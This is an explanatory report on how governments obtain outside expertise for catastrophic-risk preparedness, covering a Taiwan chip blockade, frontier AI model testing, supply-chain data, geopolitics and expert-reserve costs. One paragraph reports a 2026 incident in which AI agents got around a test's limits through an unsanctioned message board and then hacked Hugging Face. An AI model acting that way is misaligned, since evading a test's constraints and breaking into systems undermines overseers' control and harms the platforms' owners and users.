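# Why governments depend on outside experts to prepare for catastrophes, and why they struggle to hire them

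## What preparing for a catastrophe requires of a government

A catastrophic risk is a low-probability event that could kill very large numbers of people or disable functions a society depends on, such as electricity, hospitals or the food supply. The usual examples are severe pandemics and nuclear war. Newer ones are attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI) and the sudden loss of an essential import. Preparedness is the work people do before a disaster to foresee it, prevent it, limit its damage and be able to respond. The public expects governments to lead that work, but most of the people who understand these dangers in detail work for companies, universities or research institutes.

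Official definitions of a catastrophe differ in how severe an event must be. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide, and "existential risk" as the risk of human extinction. The same part of the U.S. Code also has a lesser category, the "catastrophic incident", which includes severe disruption to the economy or to government functions in a single area. British officials instead score the impact of each sudden emergency from 1 to 5, where 5 means "catastrophic" (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). A national power outage scores 5, though it would fall far short of the American standard for a global catastrophe.

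A halt in the supply of advanced computer chips from Taiwan belongs near the power outage on that spectrum. Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory, makes an estimated 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the processors that do a device's computing (Bloomberg Economics, 2026). China could interrupt that supply through a customs quarantine, a blockade or a full war, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). Bloomberg's analysts think a total blockade or a war is unlikely for now, but they expect tension to rise further without reaching either. If they are wrong, the damage would be enormous, so the case shows well what each task of preparedness demands.

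### The tasks, from identifying a risk to responding

A government first has to list what could go wrong. In Britain each risk has an "owner", usually a government department, and the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes how officials consult specialists from the civil service, universities and industry to identify risks. In the United States, the law requires consultation: *6 U.S.C. § 823* (FindLaw) obliges the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult regularly with experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Identifying risks takes people who know a field well enough to notice a danger that has never materialized. Pielke argues that experts pay too much attention to familiar hazards such as earthquakes, and too little to those that emerge from a complex, interconnected world, such as supply chain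 failures.

For Taiwan, identifying the risk requires technical knowledge of what depends on the chips. *The cost of conflict* (2024), by the Dutch think tank HCSS, distinguishes advanced chips, which drive AI, from mature ones, which are used throughout medical equipment, defense systems and cars. Taiwan makes both. The dependence also extends beyond chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on 150 Taiwanese supply chain partners for its Vera Rubin computing platform, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Most of those partners are not chip factories, so officials need to count other suppliers too.

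A government then estimates how likely each event is and how much harm it would do. British assessors work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They place its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. These likelihoods cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Assessors judge impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A future pandemic from an unknown pathogen gets the top impact score and a 5–25% likelihood of occurring within five years.

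Such numbers are much more trustworthy for some hazards than for others. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study from the research institute RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) put the annual chance of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.03% over five years. The geological record supports that estimate. For nuclear war in this century, they found estimates ranging from negligible to above 80%, and for AI they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling. A blockade of Taiwan is more like nuclear war than a supereruption, because its likelihood depends on what a few leaders decide. Geologists and statisticians can use the geological record to estimate the risk of a supereruption. For a blockade, the government needs people who study the Chinese leadership and its armed forces, and even they can offer only their judgment, since there is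 no measured frequency to rely on.

Harm is easier to model, but modeling it takes its own skills. Bloomberg's economists started with factory capacity. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. They then assumed that output falls in step with chip supply, since one missing part can stop a production line. Under that assumption, a blockade cuts production of smartphones and other advanced electronics by 60%, and of cars and home electronics by 30%. The economists used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate further losses, such as those to metal producers when car plants slow down. After adding tariffs and a shock to financial markets, they estimated that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world GDP and a US–China war 9.6%. If every industry that uses chips stopped altogether in the war scenario, the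 loss would exceed 15%.

The third task is choosing preventive measures. Willis and colleagues divide these into actions that stop an event from happening and actions that reduce its consequences. Nobody has a credible way to prevent a supereruption, so governments can only reduce its consequences. With a crisis over Taiwan, they can try to do both. Chatham House argues that only the United States can deter China militarily, but that European governments can help make Taiwan a harder target and impress on Beijing how much a crisis would harm everyone. Governments can also reduce their dependence on Taiwan by getting chip plants built elsewhere. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and three European partners are building a €10 billion plant in Dresden, but Chatham House expects alternative sources of supply to take decades. President Trump has said the United States will have half of chip manufacturing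 by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new American plants will make a meaningful difference soon enough, citing shortages of labor and water.

Choosing between these measures requires an engineer's knowledge of how quickly a plant can be built and a judgment about what China wants. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is not after Taiwan's chip factories, because its claim to the island long predates the AI boom and Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop domestic companies from having TSMC make their advanced chips. If that is right, moving production abroad would reduce the economic damage from a crisis for the rest of the world but would not make a crisis less likely.

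Governments also make plans and stockpile supplies in case prevention fails. The UN disaster agency's definition of preparedness (UNDRR, *Preparedness*, 2017) includes contingency planning, stockpiles of equipment, arrangements for coordination and public information, and training exercises. Britain reasons that many different disasters have similar consequences, so it keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams that it can use in any emergency. The U.S. Code requires catastrophe plans to include efforts to increase the domestic supply of critical goods.

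This approach works poorly for chips. Chatham House notes that, unlike oil, they are hard to stockpile or replace, because a company that switches to a different chip must change its software design and certification. Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, although it says stockpiling could soften the blow. Planners need to know who holds stock and which substitutes exist, and the answers differ by product. Battery-electric cars mostly use older types of chip that makers in other countries can replace fairly easily. Apple has no second source for the iPhone's most advanced processors, while Samsung makes about a third of its phone processors itself. Planners need the same detail for hospital equipment and power grids, and they need to know how companies will behave once the shortage starts. To find out, the Washington think tank CSIS ran closed-door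 exercises, described in *Scared Strait*, that asked investors and multinational companies how they would react to events ranging from an accidental collision to an invasion.

The last task is responding to the catastrophe. In a Taiwan crisis, ministers would have to decide which users get the remaining chips, whether to join sanctions, and how to interpret each Chinese move. Once the blockade lifted, they would need to know how soon supply could resume, and Bloomberg Economics thinks that could take months if the plants had stood idle. Ministers would need the same specialists as for the earlier tasks, but within days. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* stresses the ability to call on critical capabilities and deploy them rapidly. Mihm adds in *Eight Areas for Government Action* that the networks that work in a crisis grow out of personal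 and organizational relationships formed beforehand.

### Why no single official can answer the questions

The Taiwan example has raised questions about technology, supply chains and geopolitics, and each answer depends on the others. If a country's hospitals hold two months of spare parts, they have plenty for a six-week blockade but far too few for one that lasts a year. How long the blockade lasts depends on who escalates. Bloomberg's analysts think American intervention would probably lengthen a war, since Taiwan's defenses might otherwise collapse quickly. Whether the United States and its allies intervene or press for a quick settlement may depend on how badly the chip shortage is hurting them.

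The headline figures already contain judgments of this kind. Bloomberg's economists modeled both the war and the blockade as lasting a year, to keep the analysis simple and let readers compare scenarios. They also wrote that a war of a few months seemed plausible and that a blockade would probably end much sooner than a year. An official who takes the 5.3% figure as a forecast has accepted a geopolitical assumption, perhaps without noticing.

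A chip engineer, a logistics analyst and a specialist on the Chinese military have different training and experience, and very few people could do two of these jobs well. Bloomberg's team combined international trade data, a shipping model that covers 1,380 ports, research from the semiconductor industry and its own analysts' work on phones, cars and shipping. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *§822 Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, the American act requires the officials who lead the national assessment to work with the White House, the Treasury, the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, NASA and many others. But these agencies can only share what they already know, so if none of them employs anyone who understands chip packaging, the government has to get that knowledge elsewhere.

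### Four ways to obtain expertise

A government can employ a specialist, borrow one from another employer, ask for advice through a committee, or buy the work under contract.

A government can employ an engineer as an official if it can match enough of what industry pays. It can also borrow one for a fixed term from a university or other employer, which usually takes the engineer back afterward. Serving on a committee takes much less time. Britain's risk assessments go before panels of people from industry, charities and universities, who challenge the officials' assumptions and then return to their own jobs. A government can also contract work to a consultancy, which may be expensive, or to a research institute. For the RAND assessment of catastrophic risks, which Congress demanded, the Department of Homeland Security used a research center that RAND runs for it under contract.

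The table is only a rough comparison, since individual cases vary. An arrangement already in place when the crisis begins is nearly always faster than a new one.

| Way | Speed | Cost | Control | Knowledge that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employ | Slow to recruit; immediate once in post | A salary every year, crisis or not | High; managers set the work | Most, for as long as the person stays |
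| Borrow | Moderate; both employers must agree | Some or all of a salary, for a fixed term | Fairly high, though the specialist has ties to another employer | Some, if the specialist trains colleagues |
| Ask a committee | Days if it already meets; months if not | Low | Low; members decide how much time to give | Written advice, but little skill |
| Buy | Fast under an existing contract; slow under a new tender | Often high per day, but it ends with the contract | Limited to what the contract specifies | A report; the know-how leaves with the supplier |

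### Standing capacity, surge capacity and the informed buyer

A government can employ specialists permanently, which is called standing capacity, or call them in quickly when a crisis begins, which is called surge capacity. No government could keep a full team for every danger. The British register alone has 95 entries, and many of the specialists would spend years waiting for an event that never came. Some of the expertise therefore has to come from surge capacity, which must be ready before the crisis begins.

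In the Taiwan example, chip inventories would run out within weeks, but American federal hiring typically takes months, as O'Brien, Williams and colleagues point out in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. A government that started recruiting on the first day of a blockade would get its engineers after the chips had run out. O'Brien and colleagues propose a reserve corps of experts who already hold security clearances, and "zero-hour" contracts that an agency signs in advance and activates when it needs to. Their paper is about AI emergencies, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure, but both proposals would suit a chip shortage just as well.

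Surge capacity still depends on some permanent staff, because somebody inside has to know whom to call and what to ask them. A public body is an informed buyer if it has enough expertise of its own to commission, judge and use outside work. An official might receive two papers on Taiwan, one using Bloomberg's figure of 62% for the island's share of the most advanced chips and the other using the figure of roughly 90% found in commentary such as 19FortyFive's. An informed buyer would ask each author which chips count as "most advanced", since a narrower definition could account for much of the gap. An informed buyer would also ask what a loss estimate leaves out. The research firm Rhodium Group, for instance, calls its blockade figures conservative and partial because they exclude second-order effects, military escalation and sanctions. Asking these questions requires someone who has worked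 with the subject long enough to know that the definitions differ, though not someone who could design a chip.

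## Why the needed knowledge is mostly outside government

People learn how a complicated system fails mainly by building it, running it or studying it for years. In a few fields, governments pay for nearly all of that work. Nobody else buys American nuclear warheads, so the people who design them work in government-owned laboratories. But AI companies and chipmakers have plenty of other customers, and professors study China whether or not a ministry asks them to. An official who wants to understand a new AI model, a shortage of car parts or a speech in Beijing usually has to ask someone outside government.

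### The newest AI models

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Their staff know things about their newest model that nobody else can. They watched the training, know which experiments failed, and have usually used the model internally before its release. They also hold the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders who can only type questions into the released model have to guess everything else about it from its answers.

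An incident in July 2026 showed how much officials depend on what companies disclose. Several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked Britain's AI minister what companies must report about such incidents and how confident the government was that developers test their models properly before release.

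Governments try to learn about AI models by testing them, but they mostly test what the companies agree to provide. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST.

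Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are important for security testing because a tester learns little about whether a model can write an attack program if it refuses to try. When a model is closed, meaning the company keeps its weights private, only the company can readily supply a version without safeguards.

An executive order of June 2026 extended this voluntary system. It told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order bars using these provisions to require licensing or preclearance. The White House finished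 the framework by its August deadline, and Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that participation is voluntary. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outside researchers could not judge what it covered. Later that month, six American companies signed further voluntary safety commitments with the White House, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*.

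"Voluntary" may understate the government's power. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was in practice dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may not feel free to refuse a request. But officials can decide who gets a model, or delay its release, without understanding it. To find out whether a delay is justified, they need people who can test the model and a company willing to answer their questions.

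Britain has more of those people than most governments. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advertises "priority access to top models" but has no legal power to demand that access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

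In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It said it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days. AISI kept the same skilled staff throughout, but it could no longer count on seeing the newest American models before the public did.

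British politicians disagree about the remedy. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. They warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected mandatory independent testing. He argues that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

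A legal power would help against a company that wanted to sell in Britain and was merely reluctant to share. It would help much less against a company whose own government had told it to wait, and that company could also release its model later in Britain than elsewhere.

### Where the AI specialists work

In a November 2025 report published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the overwhelming majority of AI technical expertise is outside the federal government. They interviewed current and former officials, consulted specialists outside government and searched public information to learn where the government would find technical help in an AI emergency.

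The conclusion that most of the needed knowledge is outside government is a judgment, because nobody has a complete list of who knows what. Agencies often don't know what technical skills other agencies have, and companies are reluctant to describe their in-house expertise because doing so can reveal their commercial plans. People also change jobs so often that the distribution of expertise changes from quarter to quarter. O'Brien and colleagues call their mapping of expertise outside government a best-guess approximation. They could not estimate how many specialists work at the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, because its work is secret.

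These weaknesses probably do not overturn the main finding. The frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while CAISI, which one interviewee called the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff. To reverse that comparison, the secret agencies would have to employ a very large number of specialists who were not counted. The mapping also covers only US citizens, who can receive security clearances, even though most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Including non-citizens would make the share outside government even larger.

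The outside specialists work for several kinds of employer. One is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research body that works for the government under long-term sponsorship, such as the centers run by RAND and MITRE. The table summarizes what O'Brien and colleagues found about the specialists at each kind of employer.

| Pool | What its people offer | What makes them hard to use |
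|---|---|---|
| Companies | Nearly every skill needed; practical experience with the newest models | High pay, shares in the employer, many foreign nationals; the employer may need them in the same crisis |
| Universities | Deep theory; many young researchers hold no company shares; the academic calendar leaves room for short periods of service | Little experience of emergencies; scattered over many departments; many foreign nationals |
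| FFRDCs | Many cleared staff; existing contracts and familiarity with government | Too few AI specialists to meet the need alone |
| Nonprofits | Subjects that companies may neglect; public-interest motives and lower pay expectations | Small numbers |
| Independent researchers | Unusual specialties; flexible schedules | Résumés that hiring filters reject; seldom an exact match for the need |

The people who know the most about the newest models are therefore the hardest for an agency to borrow, and the experts it can reach fastest know less about those models. An agency facing a misbehaving model could get a MITRE team that already has clearances and a contract. But if Anthropic had built the model, the people who understood its training would still work there. This is why O'Brien and colleagues expect the government to draw on several groups of experts at once.

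Some knowledge is scarce both inside and outside government. Interviewees said that people with world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, are extremely rare. A government could instead bring in an AI researcher and a virologist, but specialists from different fields typically need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. Bringing in outside experts doesn't solve that problem unless they have already worked together.

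### Supply chains, which no one sees whole

Much of what officials need to know about supply chains is in the purchasing records of thousands of firms rather than in any expert's head.

Governments have customs data. Importers declare the type of good, using an international system of product codes, along with its value and origin. From these records, an official can learn how many dollars' worth of transistors a country bought from Malaysia last year, but generally not which factory made the silicon inside or which hospital device a transistor ended up in. Customs authorities also differ on whether a chip originates where a factory processed the silicon wafer or where another factory cut it up and packaged it. Once a chip has been soldered into a brake controller, importers declare the whole controller as a car part.

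Companies know more than this, but only about their own part of the supply chain. A car manufacturer knows its direct suppliers. It may not know who supplies them, because a supplier that names its sources risks the customer buying from those sources directly. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department reported on a survey of companies that use older types of chip. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said about half did not know where their chips came from.

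The global chip shortage of 2021 showed how little a government can know about a supply chain run by private companies. Car plants had been halting production for months by September, when the US Commerce Department asked chip producers for their inventories, order backlogs and largest customers for each product, and asked buyers which chips they could not get. Answering was voluntary, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had other tools if companies didn't respond. Some producers worried about revealing trade secrets, and TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, said it would not hand over data on specific customers.

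The department received more than 150 responses and published its findings in January 2022. The median chip user's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. With so little stock, a snowstorm or virus outbreak that closed one foreign factory for a couple of weeks could stop an American plant. The department also found that the worst shortages were in particular older types of chip, including those used in cars and medical devices, and that the main bottleneck was the capacity to make wafers. Customs statistics could not have supplied the five-day figure, because they record imports and exports rather than inventories. The request produced useful information, but only about a year after the shortage began.

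The Nexperia dispute of 2025 shows what can happen when a government acts on a supply chain that nobody fully sees. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips. Many of them cost a few cents, and cars contain hundreds of them. On September 30 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take power over the company's major decisions, because it feared Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. A few days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of them to China for packaging, so the ban cut off most of its finished products.

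Carmakers had only weeks of stock, and their European association warned that approving replacement parts would take months. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen said it was exposed even though it did not buy from Nexperia directly, because the chips were inside components it bought from other suppliers. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

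An analyst with good customs data could have seen wafers going to China and packaged chips coming back, but the trade was too small in value to look dangerous. It was dangerous because a car cannot leave the factory if it is missing a part worth a few cents, and the manufacturer must test and approve any substitute. Purchasing managers and component engineers knew this about their own products, but nobody had combined their knowledge to cover the whole industry.

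In this field, a government needs data, people from industry who know which questions to ask, and staff who keep the answers up to date. Hiring a famous expert would not do much to meet these needs. A government can compel companies to provide the data more easily than it can compel them to explain a new AI model, because officials and companies understand an inventory figure in roughly the same way. The data needs regular updates because a map of suppliers from 2021 would have been a poor guide to 2025.

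### What outsiders and officials each know about foreign governments

In geopolitics, unlike the other two fields, governments have knowledge that outsiders lack. They intercept communications, run agents, fly satellites and talk to foreign leaders in private. Outsiders instead offer long study of one country in its own language.

For example, *Active Defense* (2019), by the MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, uses Chinese-language histories, speeches and doctrinal writings to trace when and why China's armed forces have changed their strategy since 1949. Few officials could spend years on such a project, because diplomats typically change posts every few years and intelligence analysts work to short deadlines. If Beijing announces a customs quarantine of Taiwan, an intercepted message may show that coast guard ships have orders to sail. A scholar who has read decades of such announcements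 can say whether the wording resembles earlier threats that China did not carry out.

Intelligence agencies can also neglect material because it is public. In a study for the CIA, later published in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis examined why the agency's analysts had failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. Only a handful of analysts covered Iran, and they made little use of the taped sermons through which Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who would lead the revolution, reached his followers, although the cassettes circulated widely in the country. Someone who knew Persian and Shia Islam might not have predicted the revolution, but would have better understood why the sermons mattered.

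Sometimes outsiders find what the government already knows but cannot discuss. In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. The Federation of American Scientists announced a second silo field a month later. US Strategic Command replied that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. The military had given general warnings about China's nuclear buildup, but the researchers supplied locations and pictures that anyone could check. Allied governments, legislators and other researchers could then debate what the silos were for without a security clearance.

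Officials know what their own government has promised and what it intends to do, and outsiders who don't know this can misread events. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba, and only a few advisers knew. For many years scholars taught the crisis largely as a lesson in the value of firmness, partly because they didn't know about the concession. An outside specialist on China today could make a similar mistake by not knowing about a private message between Washington and Beijing.

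Outside experts' advantage is also shrinking on China, where it may matter most. China has made its archives harder to use, and in 2023 it restricted foreign access to parts of CNKI, its main database of academic papers. A government that relies on university specialists should therefore ask when they last visited China and what they can still read. The record of past advice can help answer the separate question of how accurately such specialists forecast.

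### What it would cost to keep the specialists inside

Even if a government could persuade the specialists to join, it would still have to decide whether they were worth employing permanently. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers to show what that depends on.

A standing team of 200 specialists, at $500,000 each in salary and other costs, would cost $100 million a year. The government could instead pay 200 people a retainer of $25,000 a year to stay available, which would cost $5 million. If a crisis required all of them for three months, paying them at the standing team's rate would add $125,000 each, or $25 million in total. With a 10% chance of such a crisis each year, that averages $2.5 million a year. The reserve would therefore have an expected cost of $7.5 million a year, $92.5 million less than the standing team, because the government would pay the full rate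 only during a crisis.

The standing team's advantage is speed. If the reserve arrives 14 days later, and a crisis happens in one year out of ten, the standing team saves an average of 1.4 days of delay per year. Dividing the extra cost by the days saved gives the break-even point:

$92.5 million ÷ (0.10 × 14 days) ≈ $66 million per day

The standing team is worth its extra cost only if each day without the specialists does more than about $66 million of damage that they would have prevented. The result is quite sensitive to some assumptions and hardly changes with others:

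| Assumption changed | Break-even damage per day of delay |
|---|---|
| None | $66 million |
| Crisis has a 1% yearly chance, not 10% | $677 million |
| Reserve arrives after 90 days, not 14 | $10 million |
| Standing team's everyday work is worth $50 million a year | $30 million |
| Government retains 400 people to fill 200 places | $63 million |

Bloomberg estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would cost 5.3% of world GDP, or roughly $17 billion a day. The specialists would have to prevent only about 0.4% of that loss, or $66 million a day, to break even. But most of the loss would fall on other countries, and a crisis of that size is surely less likely than one year in ten. At a 1% yearly chance, they would have to prevent about 4%. Two hundred engineers cannot end a blockade, and it is hard to say whether they could reduce the damage that much by rationing chips better. For a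 smaller emergency, such as a cyberattack on one region's hospitals, $66 million a day is a demanding threshold.

The example leaves out several things, most importantly whether the reservists would come. O'Brien and colleagues warn that an AI crisis would probably disrupt the companies too, making them reluctant to lend the people the government wants. Keeping two people on retainer for every place barely changes the result in the table, but it solves the problem only if absences are independent, as when one reservist is ill and another is abroad, and not if a single event keeps most of them at their regular jobs. The government could reduce this risk by recruiting from many employers, including universities and FFRDCs, and by agreeing the terms of release in advance.

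The calculation also treats every day of delay as equally harmful. In a fast cyberattack, nearly all the damage may come in the first 48 hours, and a reserve that arrives on day 14 would help only with the cleanup. In a pandemic or a long blockade, the 14 days would matter less. The figures also leave out the cost of clearances, exercises and an office to run the reserve, as well as differences in quality. Reservists who work on new AI models every day may be more up to date than permanent officials, but the officials will know how to get a ministry to make a decision.

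A standing team also does useful work between crises. It can test models, find weak points in supply chains and perhaps prevent the emergency altogether. In the example, that work could easily be worth more than the team's faster response. The reserve also compares very well with having no arrangement. Suppose a government without one needed 90 days to recruit the same people at the same rate. The retainers cost $5 million a year and save an average of 7.6 days of delay, so they pay for themselves if each day costs more than about $660,000. A government could consider that threshold low even if it doubts that 200 permanent specialists are justified.

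### What has to stay inside

Even if outside experts know more and cost less, a government needs some experts of its own, because without them it could not tell which outsiders to trust.

A government preparing for a catastrophe cannot choose advisers by their track records, the way a patient who knows nothing about surgery can choose a surgeon by asking how earlier patients fared. If an adviser says that a dangerous event has a 2% chance of happening within five years and it does not happen, nobody has learned much about the adviser. The government must therefore judge the adviser's reasoning, which takes someone who knows the subject. Without such a person, it is likely to rely on reputation, confidence or price. O'Brien and colleagues found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI specialists quickly, so an agency may struggle even to recognize a good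 candidate.

Many outsiders also have a stake in the advice they give. An AI researcher may own shares in a company whose value depends on whether officials call its model safe. In the House of Commons letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford intended to remain chair of a British public body that funds research while taking a senior role at Anthropic, and asked the minister what safeguards were in place. Biased advice can still be correct, and people with no connection to the industry may know too little to be useful. But ministers need help noticing what an adviser has left out.

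AISI, which employs such people, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government without technical staff could have heard the same warning from an outside critic and reassurance from a company, and had no good way to judge which was right.

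In-house experts can come under pressure too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the American center's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A government salary removes a commercial interest, but it does not protect an expert from a superior who prefers a particular answer. So a government still needs outsiders who can check its staff's work and say publicly what they find.

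The government can be an informed buyer without permanently employing all 200 specialists. In the example above, it could employ 20 permanently for $10 million a year and keep the other 180 in reserve for an expected $6.75 million a year. This would cost $9.25 million a year more than keeping all 200 in reserve. But the permanent staff would already know whom to call and could have the problem described by the time the others arrived. If that cut the reserve's delay from 14 days to seven, employing them would pay for itself once each day of delay cost more than about $13 million. This calculation leaves out the value of their work in the other nine years.

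Those 20 would have several jobs that the government cannot safely hand over. They would decide what to ask, which is harder than it sounds. The Commerce Department learned about the five-day inventories because someone thought to ask for them. They would choose the outside experts, check their work and consult a second group when the first was unconvincing. They would combine outside advice with secret intelligence, since scholars cannot see the intelligence and the officers who handle it may lack the scholars' expertise. Between crises, they would keep contracts, clearances and contact lists current and run exercises with the outside experts. They would also be the only specialists available in the first days of an emergency, before anyone else arrived.

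Experts should make sure that ministers understand their choices, but some decisions should not belong to experts, whether inside or outside government. A chip engineer can estimate how many ventilators or missiles a country could build from its remaining stock of chips, but choosing between them is a political decision. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks from AI society should accept.

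## How outside advisers are used and how well their advice has held up

A government that wants outside experts to help it prepare for a catastrophe must first decide who may ask them questions, who pays them and what form their answers take. Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and the European Union have each done this differently. The British arrangement relies on scientists lending their time during an emergency. It faced the hardest test of the four in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a public inquiry has since examined it in detail.

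### Four arrangements for getting advice

The British government gets scientific advice in a crisis from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). According to UK Government guidance, the emergency committee COBR activates SAGE, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser chairs it. SAGE has no standing members. Its organizers invite scientists from government, universities and industry with expertise relevant to the emergency, and attendance can change between meetings.

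During the pandemic, most of the questions put to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Sub-groups of specialists did much of the analysis. One of them, SPI-M-O, compared epidemic models from several universities. Ministers received minutes written as a single consensus statement, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, briefed them in person. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's second report, counted 105 meetings between January 2020 and February 2022 and more than 350 scientists who took part. Most were unpaid. Their universities bore the cost until the government gave the worst-affected ones a lump sum to cover duties such as teaching, according to the Government Office for Science's *Scientific Advisory Group for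 Emergencies (SAGE) coronavirus (COVID-19) response membership* (2021).

In the 2022 act, the US Congress called for an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. According to Pielke, the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gave the job to the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that RAND runs for the department. RAND's salaried researchers did the work at the department's expense, so nobody had to recruit volunteers. They published a report on six threats at the end of October 2024, which RAND introduced to its readers in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

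Congress had asked for that report within a year of the act becoming law, but it took 22 months, and the next one is due ten years after it. The chapter on AI will be too outdated to be useful long before then, though a ten-year wait hardly matters for supervolcanoes.

The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security asks a permanent network of institutes, the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), what could disrupt Dutch society. Seven organizations form the network's core group, according to an analysis published by BIC-RHR. For ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*, they were the public health institute RIVM, the research organization TNO, the think tank Clingendael, the consultancy SEO Amsterdam Economics, the justice ministry's research center and both intelligence services. Four of the seven are government bodies, which pay their analysts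 from their ordinary budgets.

The analysts study existing research, write scenarios and consult other specialists. They then score every threat for likelihood and impact on the same scale, so ministers can compare a flood with a cyberattack. The government uses the results in its national security strategy, and ministry advisers told the BIC-RHR analysts that the assessment was crucial in shaping it. RIVM, which runs the secretariat, says the government chose a network because national security covers too many disciplines for one institute, and because it wanted continuity. The network also brings together intelligence officers and academic researchers, who can correct each other. In 2026 it was still responsible for the national assessment and helped the country's 25 safety regions agree on a method for assessing their own risks, according to NIPV's *Handleiding Regionale risico-inventarisatie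 en analyse* (2026). The network's weakness is that most of its members get much of their money from the state they advise.

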